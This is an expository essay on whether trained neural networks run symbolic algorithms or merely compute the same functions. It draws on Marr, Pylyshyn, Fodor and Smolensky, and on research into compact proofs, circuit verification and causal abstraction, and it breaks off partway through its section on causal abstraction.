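# Do trained neural networks run symbolic algorithms, or only compute the same functions?

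## What it means to say how a network computes something

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, chooses these numbers by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones on many examples. Networks trained this way add numbers, sort lists, translate between languages and write software. Showing that a network does one of these things correctly does not show how it does it. A person who adds two long numbers on paper follows recognisable steps that act on digits and carries. A trained network that returns the same sums may follow that procedure, a different one, or nothing that anyone would recognise as a procedure over digits.

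An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure with intermediate results. A symbolic algorithm is one whose steps act on discrete, meaningful items such as digits, words or truth values. In the 1980s, cognitive scientists argued over whether networks run such algorithms, but the networks were small and the argument was mainly about the human mind. The question is now a practical one about the networks themselves, because researchers can record or alter anything inside a trained network.

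### Inside a trained network

A network takes in numbers. A picture enters as brightness values, and text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers. The numbers then pass through a series of layers, which in the simplest design consist of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the total. One common rule turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

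A network can be small enough to write out in full. One such network has twenty-five parameters, with four input bits and a single layer of four units between input and output. All sixteen weights into that layer are 1, and the four biases are 0, −1, −2 and −3. If s is the number of ones in the input, the four activations are s, s − 1, s − 2 and s − 3, with any negative value replaced by zero. The output is 1 plus a weighted sum of these activations, with the weights −1, 2, −2 and 2. For s = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the output is 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the network returns 1 exactly when the number of ones is even.

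Current language models are transformers, which add another kind of component called attention. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, at each token's position. An attention head scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions to the current vector. This is how information about one word reaches another. Because the scores depend on the input, information travels along different paths in different sentences.

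Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate every activation exactly for any input. But as Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, one could write out an entire language model as a single mathematical function and still have no explanation of its behaviour in a given context. They use the name "Re-description Fallacy" for attempts to settle what a model can do by observing that it only multiplies matrices or only predicts the next token. These observations hold for every model of the type, whatever procedure it follows, so they cannot distinguish one procedure from another. An explanation must identify the parts, what each contributes, and how their organisation produces the behaviour, as one might do for a mechanical clock. A good explanation also includes what would change if someone altered a part. Millière and Buckner take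 this test from a view of causation on which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

Attention scores and probing both fall short of that test. A high attention score suggests that the head is processing the word in question, but it does not establish what information moved or what later layers did with it. In probing, a researcher trains a separate classifier to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare the case to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

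### One function, two algorithms

A function, in the mathematical sense, is a pairing of inputs with outputs. It leaves open what happens in between. A small example makes the gap visible. The operation XNOR takes two bits and returns 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. Here are two procedures that apply it to four bits:

- the adjacent pairing: XNOR(XNOR(a1, a2), XNOR(a3, a4))
- the alternate pairing: XNOR(XNOR(a1, a3), XNOR(a2, a4))

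The two formulas return the same output on all sixteen inputs because XNOR(x, y) equals the remainder when 1 + x + y is divided by 2. Substituting this into either formula gives the remainder when 3 + a1 + a2 + a3 + a4 is divided by 2, which is 1 when the number of ones is even and 0 when it is odd. A sum does not depend on how its terms are grouped, so the pairing does not affect the answer, though it does affect the intermediate results.

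| Input | Intermediate results, adjacent pairing | Intermediate results, alternate pairing | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1010 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0100 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1001 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The two procedures produce the same intermediate results on the eight inputs where a2 and a3 are equal. On the other eight, both intermediate results differ. Testing a device's outputs cannot show which procedure it follows. Neither can a proof that the device is right on all sixteen inputs, since the proof would hold equally for both procedures. Telling them apart requires examining the intermediate results. For example, flipping only a3 changes the first intermediate result under the alternate pairing but not under the adjacent one.

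The twenty-five-number network computes this same function but follows neither procedure. Its units respond only to the number of ones, so the inputs 1100 and 1010, which each contain two, produce identical activations throughout. But XNOR(a1, a2) is 1 for 1100 and 0 for 1010, while XNOR(a1, a3) is 0 for 1100 and 1 for 1010, so the activations don't contain the intermediate results of either pairing. It is more accurate to say that the network counts the ones (the first unit's activation is the count) and then computes whether the count is even.

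It is easy to agree that the algorithms in this example differ, but other cases are harder to judge, and logicians have no settled definition of "the same algorithm". If a device runs the adjacent pairing but computes the pair a3, a4 before the pair a1, a2, most people would say it runs the same algorithm. If it builds each XNOR out of simpler operations such as AND and NOT, people will start to disagree. Yiannis Moschovakis has proposed treating algorithms as mathematical objects in their own right, defined by systems of recursive equations, so that sameness becomes a precise relation between them. Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich have argued that no equivalence relation on programs captures what people mean by "the same algorithm", partly because people's judgments depend on the purpose of the comparison. A series of small rewrites, each of which seems to preserve the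 algorithm, may also end in a program that nobody would identify with the original. A claim that a network runs a particular algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which intermediate results matter and how finely to divide the computation into steps.

### Marr's three levels

Cognitive science has a standard way of separating what a system computes from how it computes it, which the vision scientist David Marr set out in his book *Vision* (1982). One of his examples is a supermarket cash register. The top level of his analysis, the computational level, covers what the register computes and why. The register adds prices because addition fits what shoppers and shopkeepers regard as a fair bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Buying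 an item and then returning it for a refund should leave the bill unchanged. Marr observes that addition is the operation that meets these constraints, regardless of how the numbers are written or what machine adds them.

An explanation at the algorithmic level describes how a system computes a function. It specifies a representation for the inputs and outputs and a procedure for getting from one to the other. A cash register typically uses decimal numerals and adds from the rightmost digit, carrying when a sum exceeds nine. The choice of representation matters because it makes some information easier to extract and other information harder. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal notation and powers of two in binary, while Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. Several algorithms can usually work with the same representation, and one may be faster while another handles slightly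 inaccurate data better.

The implementation level concerns the physical device. A child adding on paper and the wires of a cash register may carry out the same algorithm, though they have nothing physical in common. Marr also gives the example of a machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that runs the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

In Marr's account, the three levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing the function or the hardware is not enough to identify the algorithm. Marr thought behaviour could help, because different algorithms tend to fail differently when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio designed two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes, both based on the same theory of what the visual system has to compute. They concluded, mainly from evidence about human perception,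 that the brain does not use the first but uses something roughly like the second. A network's mistakes may provide the same sort of evidence, but not when the procedures being compared are both correct on every input, as the two pairings are.

The levels are not straightforward to apply to a trained network. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that earlier writers applied them to learning. The goal was to choose actions that earn reward, the algorithm was the training method, and the implementation was the network design and software. This scheme helps people design training runs, but it leaves out what the finished network does. Applying it to the finished network without further interpretation is trivial, because one can only say that the vectors are the representations and that the forward pass, the whole run of arithmetic from input to output,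 is the algorithm. The "algorithm" of the twenty-five-number network would then consist of multiplications, additions and cut-offs, with no mention of counting.

Davies and Khakzar divide the work into semantic interpretation, which identifies what properties a network's internal states represent, and algorithmic interpretation, which identifies what operations the network performs on those states. Marr put representation and algorithm on one level, but it is useful to separate them for networks because we can have good evidence about one and none about the other.

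### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew the same distinction for computer models of human reasoning, which might give the same answers as people without reasoning as they do. Two systems are weakly equivalent when they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent when they also do so by the same algorithm, running on the same functional architecture. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) matches weak equivalence to agreement at Marr's computational level and strong equivalence to agreement at his algorithmic level.

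The LibreTexts chapter *Implementing Architectures* describes a system's functional architecture as the source of the primitive operations from which algorithms are built. A program that multiplies by repeated addition is short on a machine that can add in one step, and longer on one that can only combine single digits. Without an independent way to tell which operations are primitive, a modeller could call any convenient step primitive and claim that the model matches the system. For minds, Pylyshyn's test was "cognitive impenetrability", under which an operation belongs to the fixed architecture if a person's goals and beliefs cannot influence how it works.

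At the lowest level, a trained network performs known arithmetic operations, which do not include "compare these two bits" or "carry the one." An analyst who describes the network in such terms is treating many multiplications as a single step, and needs a reason for grouping them that way.

Richardson and colleagues consider Pylyshyn's standard too strict for comparing brains with transformers. They rename his relation "hard equivalence", set it aside as neither attainable nor desirable for AI, and use "strong equivalence" for a match on seven broad features of problem solving, such as trial and revision. This looser notion may be useful for comparing people with machines, but it would not distinguish the adjacent pairing from the alternate one. Pylyshyn's original sense is therefore the relevant one for deciding whether a network runs a given algorithm.

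A language model called Centaur illustrates how closely a model can match human behavior with only weak equivalence. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained it on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. On tasks outside its training, it predicts people's choices better than models that psychologists designed for those tasks. But it often still fits those choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or replace them with misleading ones. The people in the experiments had read and acted on the instructions, so Centaur evidently reaches many of the same answers by a different process.

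### The dispute over symbols

Nothing so far rules out a network running a symbolic algorithm. In 1988 connectionists, who built models of thinking from networks of simple units, were in dispute with defenders of an older view over whether networks offered a real alternative to such algorithms as an account of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older view, which they called Classical, and tied it to two claims. The first is that mental representations have parts that are themselves representations, and that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. The second is that how mental processes operate on a representation depends on that structure.

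"Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", and the same rule works however complicated P and Q are. The connectionist machine has one node labeled "A and B" and another labeled "A", and activity in the first causes activity in the second. The second label is part of the first, but the second node is not part of the first node. The machine would run the same without the labels, which only help the person drawing the diagram. Researchers today often name units and directions in activation space, and a structured name likewise does not give structure to the thing it names.

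Fodor and Pylyshyn count a machine as Classical only if the physical counterparts of its symbols and of their structure cause its behavior, so finding symbols in it is not enough. They do not require the machine to contain written rules, because a program can be wired in. But the data, meaning the expressions the machine operates on, must be explicit. The absence of written rules in a network's weights therefore does not refute the claim that the network runs a symbolic algorithm.

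Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against connectionism rests on what they call systematicity. People who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Somebody who had learned English from a phrase book, one sentence at a time, might know the first and not the second, but no native speaker is in that position. This connection is expected if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, but it is an accident that needs a special explanation if each thought is a node with no internal parts. They conclude that, because thought is systematic, the mind's architecture at the level of representations is not a connectionist network.

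They left networks a lesser role, as hardware that might implement a Classical machine. An ordinary computer can likewise be described at one level as a web of switching elements across which excitation spreads, and at another as a machine that stores and processes symbols. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, puts the resulting challenge as a dilemma. Connectionists who cannot explain systematicity have an inadequate theory, and those who explain it by implementing a language of thought have no rival theory. Several researchers built networks in reply, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that it had generally been unclear whether those networks met the challenge. This was plausibly in part because nobody could say what would show whether a network was merely implementing a symbolic process.

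The connectionist Paul Smolensky sought a position that the dilemma leaves out. His first statement of it, *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), treated rules as an approximation. At the lower level, a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once. At a higher level, the outcome can look like hard rules applied one after another. The two descriptions differ where actual performance deviates from the rules.

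Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, accepts that the inputs and outputs of thought are structures built from symbols, but denies that thinking consists of operations on those symbols. His argument uses tensor product representations, which encode trees of symbols as vectors. In this encoding, extracting the left or right branch of a tree and joining two trees into a larger one can both be done with linear transformations, that is, by multiplying by fixed matrices. One example is a function that converts the structure of a passive sentence, "Few world leaders are admired by George Bush", into a representation of its meaning, with "admire" first, then George Bush, then the few world leaders. Written as a symbolic program, the function takes seven extractions and two joinings. Because chains and sums of linear transformations are also linear transformations, the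 whole program can be reduced to one matrix, and a network with a single layer of connections can convert the encoded sentence into the encoded meaning in one parallel step.

The network never produces the intermediate trees that the program would. Smolensky concludes that "there is no algorithm over symbols that describes the internal processes". The matrix can be seen as a compressed form of the program in the sense that it is obtained by combining the matrices for the nine operations. But describing the network as extracting a branch, then extracting a branch of that branch, implies intermediate states that never occur. In the four-bit example, the absence of such states was the reason for denying that the counting network ran either pairing.

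The result covers only functions built from these tree operations and from simple substitutions of one symbol for another. Smolensky describes the extension to a larger class as work in progress. For grammar he uses a different method, in which a network settles into the state that best satisfies a set of numerical constraints. In a simplified version, a tree loses 3 points for each symbol and regains 1 for the symbol's legitimate parent and 1 for each of two legitimate daughters, so fully grammatical trees score 0 and all others score less. The network needs a further process to push it from a compromise between trees towards a definite one, and Smolensky had no proof for this combination, only simulations of simple cases. The most important limit is that he worked out the weights by hand. The theorem therefore shows that a network could compute a symbolic function without running a symbolic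 algorithm, but it doesn't show what training produces.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's opposing argument also leaves open whether a particular trained network runs a symbolic algorithm. It concerns what human thought must be like, and they accept that a network can implement a Classical machine. We can't tell from either side's argument which kind of network a given training run will produce, so we have to investigate each network.

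### Three claims about a network

People who say that a network "does addition" or "has learned the rule" may be asserting any of three things.

1. **The network computes a function.** It returns the right outputs for a stated range of inputs, to a stated accuracy. Testing every input, or a mathematical proof, can establish this. For the four-bit example, sixteen tests are enough.
2. **The network holds symbolic representations.** Some of its internal states stand for discrete items such as a digit, a word or a truth value, and later parts of the network use them as such. A successful probe supports the first half of this and leaves the second half open.
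3. **The network runs a symbolic algorithm.** Its intermediate states correspond to the algorithm's intermediate results, and each leads to the next as the algorithm prescribes, so that changing one of them by hand changes what follows in the way the algorithm predicts. Causal abstraction is the formal version of this requirement.

A claim about the algorithm implies the other two, at least for the inputs and intermediate results it covers, but they do not imply it. The counting network computes the same function as the adjacent pairing but holds none of its intermediate results. In Smolensky's tree network, the input and output states encode structures of symbols, and a linguist could write down the function from one to the other in symbols, but the network does not run the nine-step program that the linguist would write.

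## Formal proofs of what a network computes

Anyone who runs a network can get a formal proof of its output without further analysis. A list of every multiplication, addition and cut-off that a network f performs on an input x, ending with the output y, proves that f(x) = y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this record, or trace, the "straightforward explanation" of the output. They place it at Marr's implementation level and don't rate it highly. It is as long as the computation and leaves out any features or concepts the network may have learned.

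Tracing a network on every possible input proves which function it computes, but a reader could check all sixteen traces of the four-bit network line by line without noticing that it counts the ones. This method, called brute force, soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer.

A compact proof bounds a network's accuracy with much less computation than brute force. The idea came from researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of trained networks. They expected that understanding a network's mechanism would help people write shorter proofs about it, so the length of the best available proof would measure how much anyone had understood. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading any explanation of a network's mechanism on both accuracy and simplicity. A compact proof does not by itself show that the network runs the algorithm on which the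 proof relies.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote proofs about transformers trained to return the largest number in a short list. In the main experiments, the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Each transformer has only one layer and one attention head. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

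There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running one network on all of them takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Jason Gross estimated in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025) that this would take a minute or a minute and a half. But each number added to the list multiplies the number of operations by at least 64, and there are more than 10¹⁸ possible lists of ten numbers.

Each proof consists of a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument, done on paper, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network. The paper argument is short and the same for every network, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs. They also measure its tightness, which is how close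 the certified accuracy comes to the true accuracy. Without any insight into the network's mechanism, a program can shorten the proof only by making the bound looser. A program that always returns zero gives a valid but useless bound, and running a perfect network on half the possible lists certifies only 50% accuracy.

To do better, the researchers analyzed the parts of one network and then confirmed their findings on all 151. The attention head gives each number in the list a score that depends almost entirely on the number's size, and very little on its position or on the last number in the list, where the network produces its answer. When a number goes up by one, its score rises by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The head then raises each number's output score in proportion to that number's weight.

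Given 50, 12, 31 and 7, the head puts nearly all its weight on 50. Given 50, 49, 49 and 49, it puts only about 53% on 50 and the rest on the three 49s. The usual program for finding the largest number goes through the list and keeps the largest seen so far. The transformer keeps no running maximum, and its head outputs a weighted average of the list rather than a single number from it.

The longest of the shortened proofs uses little of this. Because attention takes weighted averages, a network that is right on certain simpler lists must also be right on the original. These contain only the original's largest number, its last number and at most one other number from it, repeated as needed. The program therefore checks only lists with at most three distinct numbers, and assumes the least favourable order for each. The number of operations now scales with the cube of the number of possible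 values (64), however long the list is. For lists of four, the program needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still certifies 95.3% accuracy on average.

Proofs shorter than this can't examine every combination of three numbers, so they must treat attention and copying separately and combine the worst case of each. This requires details of the mechanism. For example, the attention score depends almost only on a number's size, so a program can replace the 64-by-64 table of scores with one rising list of 64 values and a bound on the remainder. If two quantities both depend on the largest number, minimising them separately may use 20 as the largest number for one and 60 for the other. Moving the shared part into one of the two quantities reduces this error, and in one proof it raises the certified accuracy from 35% to 70%.

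| Proof | Operations | Mean certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Lists with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Attention and copying bounded separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column is the researchers' measure of understanding. It counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the free numbers still needed to specify the network's behaviour if the network had all the structure the proof assumes. A brute-force proof assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ numbers. Across 102 kinds of proof, shorter ones tend to leave fewer unexplained dimensions. Gross calls the search for a reasonably short proof "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can find one without understanding the network.

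Part of that correlation probably follows from the definitions, since a program that examines fewer cases has to assume more structure. Comparing proofs of the same length is more informative. Among proofs that use the simplified attention scores, the certified accuracy is higher for networks whose real scores are closer to the simplification. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounts for about 41% of the variation in certified accuracy between networks. So the accuracy a proof certifies depends on whether its description of the weights is right.

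### Errors without structure

The certified accuracy falls from 95% to 70% even though the networks are right more than 99.9% of the time. The drop comes from the parts of a network that nobody has explained. A proof has to assume that these parts take whatever values would do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". In the real network, the effects of these parts are small and mostly cancel. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 100.

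The problem gets worse when such errors pass through several steps. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. If a program simplifies the finished product, the error is small. Simplifying each matrix first takes less computation, but if the program then assumes that the errors combine in the worst way, its error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the certified accuracy drops to nearly zero.

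The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a proof must bound every interaction between parts of a network, even those that play no role in the behaviour, and that a lack of structure is notoriously hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though everyone expects it. ARC prefers estimates that assume there is no structure until someone finds some. For the networks that find the largest number, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds, but they are not guarantees. Gross is more hopeful. He told AXRP that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle, and suggested adjusting networks after training to suppress the noise.

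Proofs of this kind also took a lot of manual work, because each network and task needed a new one. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the activations of many layers from a single list of features, few of which are active at once. The recipe treats each unit in the original network as if only its strongest feature mattered, and counts the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature supplies on average only 30% of what a unit receives. The resulting bound is informative for a single layer of units in a small language model that writes children's stories, but vacuous for the whole model.

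### Combining permutations

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) uses compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks. Each network takes two rearrangements (permutations) of five objects as input, and its task is to find the single permutation that has the same effect as carrying out one after the other. There are 120 permutations of five objects, and with this operation they form a mathematical group called S₅. The networks have one hidden layer and give a score to each of the 120 possible answers. There are 14,400 pairs of inputs, few enough to check by brute force.

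Two teams had already explained such networks in different ways. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda started from the fact that permutations can be represented as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. They noticed that each hidden unit's weights are built from the entries of one such family of matrices, and concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues noticed that the weights are nearly constant over certain blocks of permutations, called cosets, and proposed an algorithm that uses these blocks. Wu and colleagues found that both observations were true of all the networks they examined. Neither of the first two teams had explained how the units work together. The matrix account did not explain the nonlinear step, and the coset account was compatible with many settings of the weights, including some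 that would perform badly.

The new account starts from a finite set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. In the simplest case for S₅, there are five evenly spaced vectors, one for each of the five places an object can occupy. Each place has a fixed value, and there are twenty-five hidden units, one for every pair of places i and j. To compute the effect of permutation y followed by permutation x, the unit for i and j takes the value of the place from which x moves an object to i and subtracts the value of the place to which y moves the object at j. If the combined permutation moves j to i, these are the same place, so the difference is zero and the unit is off. If the difference is positive, the unit is on and lowers the score of every answer that moves j to i relative to the answers that don't.

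Each possible answer moves five objects, so five of the units can lower its score. For the correct answer, all five are off. For a wrong answer, the five differences add up to zero, because each height appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the heights are all different, the differences can't all be zero, so at least one is positive and lowers the wrong answer's score. This argument covers all 14,400 pairs. The network works by eliminating wrong answers, which is very different from the obvious procedure of looking up where y sends each object and then where x sends it from there. Real networks add together several such circuits, some based on larger sets of vectors.

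Wu and colleagues turned the account into a program that bounds accuracy in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, using the real network's weights and a label for each unit.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to every wrong one.
3. Bound how far the scores of the real network can differ from those of the idealised one.
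4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference. On these pairs the real network must be right.

The second step needs only one run of the idealised network, because the network's scores depend only on how a candidate answer differs from the correct one, which makes the margin the same for every pair. If the explanation is false, the idealised network will be far from the real one, and the certified accuracy will be low but the guarantee will still hold.

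The team trained 100 networks. Brute force took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. The new program took 0.75 seconds and certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, but it certified nothing for about half. A similar program based on the coset account certified nothing for any network.

Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did differ from the explanation. In some, the heights varied among the units in a circuit. These networks had larger weights and a worse training score, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no unit. The researchers speculate that these networks approximate the full sum as one approximates an integral, a method Chun Hei Yip and colleagues had found in networks trained on modular addition. The 55 networks with neither defect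 have a mean certified accuracy of 91.7%.

### Circuits with verified outputs

Compact proofs are meant to cover all inputs and need an explanation to start from. Neural network verifiers are general-purpose programs that work on a limited region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. Given a region and a condition on the output, a verifier tries to prove that the condition holds at every point in the region, even if there are infinitely many. It usually does this by computing upper and lower bounds on the values in each layer, instead of single values.

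*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies formal verification to circuits, the parts of a network that researchers think produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing activations in the rest of the network at zero or at their averages, then checking on some sample inputs whether the output stays about the same. But a circuit that passes this test can still fail on inputs very close to the samples. Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and the circuit into one larger network, and use a verifier to bound the difference between their output scores.

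They certify two kinds of agreement, each within a stated tolerance. The first holds for any input in the region, with the rest of the network kept at fixed values. The second holds for each of the given examples, with the rest of the network taking any values it takes on inputs from the region.

The experiments used small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, a sample-based search found circuits of about 13 units in a third of a second, but only 19% of them agreed with the network throughout the region. A search that kept only certified circuits took about ten minutes and found circuits of about 16 units. For a network that classifies small photographs, 46.5% of the circuits from the sample-based search agreed with the network throughout the region, and the certified search took nearly 50 minutes. Verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

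Researchers generally prefer the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate these meanings with a toy network that has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The first component holds x₂. The second and third both hold x₁, the fourth and fifth both hold x₁ XOR x₂ (which is 1 when the bits differ), and the sixth always holds 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which always equals x₂ because the duplicates cancel.

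| Type of minimal circuit | What it requires | Example (components) |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is some component whose removal breaks the circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | 1 |

A search that removes components one at a time can get stuck at a locally minimal circuit, where no single component can be removed but a group still could be. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search reaches a subset-minimal circuit, from which no group can be removed either, if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. They also give conditions under which certifying both kinds of agreement together guarantees that this condition holds. To approach the smallest possible circuit, they look for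 small groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest set with a component from every group found is a lower limit on circuit size, and some circuits from the one-at-a-time search matched it.

None of this determines which algorithm the network runs. In the toy network, components 2 and 4 form a circuit that computes x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, then combines them so that x₁ cancels, leaving x₂. Component 1 alone is a circuit that copies x₂. Both circuits agree with the full network on every input, and neither contains anything superfluous, but their intermediate results differ. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs "behavioural faithfulness". Their "explanatory faithfulness" also requires the steps of the explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer, which the certificates of Hadad and colleagues don't address. *Certified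 Circuits* (2026) guarantees a different property, the stability of the circuit itself, by leaving out components whose membership is unstable.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) certifies a property of intermediate states in language models. Researchers often study these models through sparse replacement networks, which imitate a model's layers using features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to bound the largest difference between a layer and its replacement over a region meant to include the effects of swapping words for synonyms. In the small language model GPT-2, the differences grow enough in later layers that they doubt the features still mean much. Loose bounds don't fully explain this growth, because a direct search for bad cases also found larger differences in those layers.

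Retraining one of the replacements to make it easier to verify reduced the certified difference by about 90%, but even then only two or three of its twenty most active features were guaranteed to remain among the top twenty. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when a single word is replaced with a synonym. The verifier also can't propagate a region of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff construct a separate region at each layer. The resulting certificates don't combine into a certificate for the entire computation.

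### Does a short proof identify the algorithm?

Gross and colleagues contrast their work with earlier studies of small networks by writing that "we formally prove that a transformer implements an algorithm". Their theorems are about accuracy, which depends only on the function the network computes. If the theorems also establish that the network implements an algorithm, that must be because of how the proofs work.

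There is a good argument that these proofs depend on a network's internal structure as well as on the function it computes. The proofs that certify about 70% accuracy use roughly 2²¹ operations, but there are 2²⁴ lists, so the program can't perform even one operation per list. It has to use some property of the weights that covers many lists at once, and if the weights didn't have that property, the certified accuracy would be low. The results for the permutation networks support this. All 100 computed practically the same function, but the proof worked for about half of them and failed for others that had a different internal structure.

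However, the property that makes a proof short need not be a step in the computation. ARC gives the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight input bits and always returns TRUE. Checking this by brute force takes 256 cases. But the circuit has two halves that read the same inputs, and wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate, with the NOT gates arranged to match. By De Morgan's laws, which relate AND and OR through negation, the second half always gives the opposite of the first. The final gate returns TRUE if either half does, so the output is always TRUE. This fully explains the output, but no gate compares the two halves or applies De Morgan's laws. The gates also compute fourteen intermediate results that the proof does not use, and the proof would still work if the halves computed something else, as long as they remained opposites.

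The short proof that the four-bit procedures in the previous section agree also uses a quantity that neither procedure computes, the sum of the four bits. If we could read the algorithm off the proof, we would attribute the same algorithm to both procedures and be wrong about both. For the permutation networks, the argument that every wrong answer loses points depends on five differences adding up to zero, but no unit adds them up. The proofs about the largest number use a fact about weighted averages to reduce all lists to those with three distinct numbers, but the transformer doesn't perform this reduction. Gross and colleagues also have 102 kinds of proof for the same networks, which doesn't mean that the networks run 102 algorithms.

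So the inference fails as a general rule, but one can still learn about the algorithm from a proof's intermediate steps. Some of the proofs about the largest number bound how attention scores rise with a number's size and how well the head copies. These are quantities inside the network that the answer depends on. A tight bound obtained this way is strong evidence that the network attends to large numbers and copies them. The facts about averages and symmetry explain why that mechanism gives correct answers, but are not part of it.

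We learn less from a failed proof than from a successful one. The coset account describes something real about the weights, but the program based on it certified nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they wrote that program, since there is no formal procedure for turning an informal explanation into a proof. They also repeated the experiments in which Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account by altering a network's internal states, this time on a network for which they knew the account was false. The results still pointed in the same direction, so these experiments couldn't confirm the account, though a different outcome would have been strong evidence against it.

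## Experiments that change a network's internal states

If a device runs the adjacent pairing, overwriting the result of its first comparison should change its output as the pairing predicts. Researchers can test this by stopping a network partway through a run, overwriting some activations and letting it finish. In the theory of causal abstraction, the network and the algorithm are a detailed and a simple description of the same causal system, and the simple one must correctly predict the effects of interventions on the detailed one.

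### Causal models and alignment maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that determines its value from other variables. The adjacent pairing has seven variables: the input bits x1 to x4, B1 = XNOR(x1, x2), B2 = XNOR(x3, x4), and the output C = XNOR(B1, B2). The model runs forward from the inputs, and an intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. For example, setting B2 to 1 cuts it off from x3 and x4, so C equals B1 whatever those two bits are.

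A network is a causal model with one variable for each unit. Comparing it with an algorithm requires an alignment map, which assigns a separate group of units to each of the algorithm's variables and may leave some units out. For each group, the map also includes a rule that translates that group's activations into a value of the matching variable.

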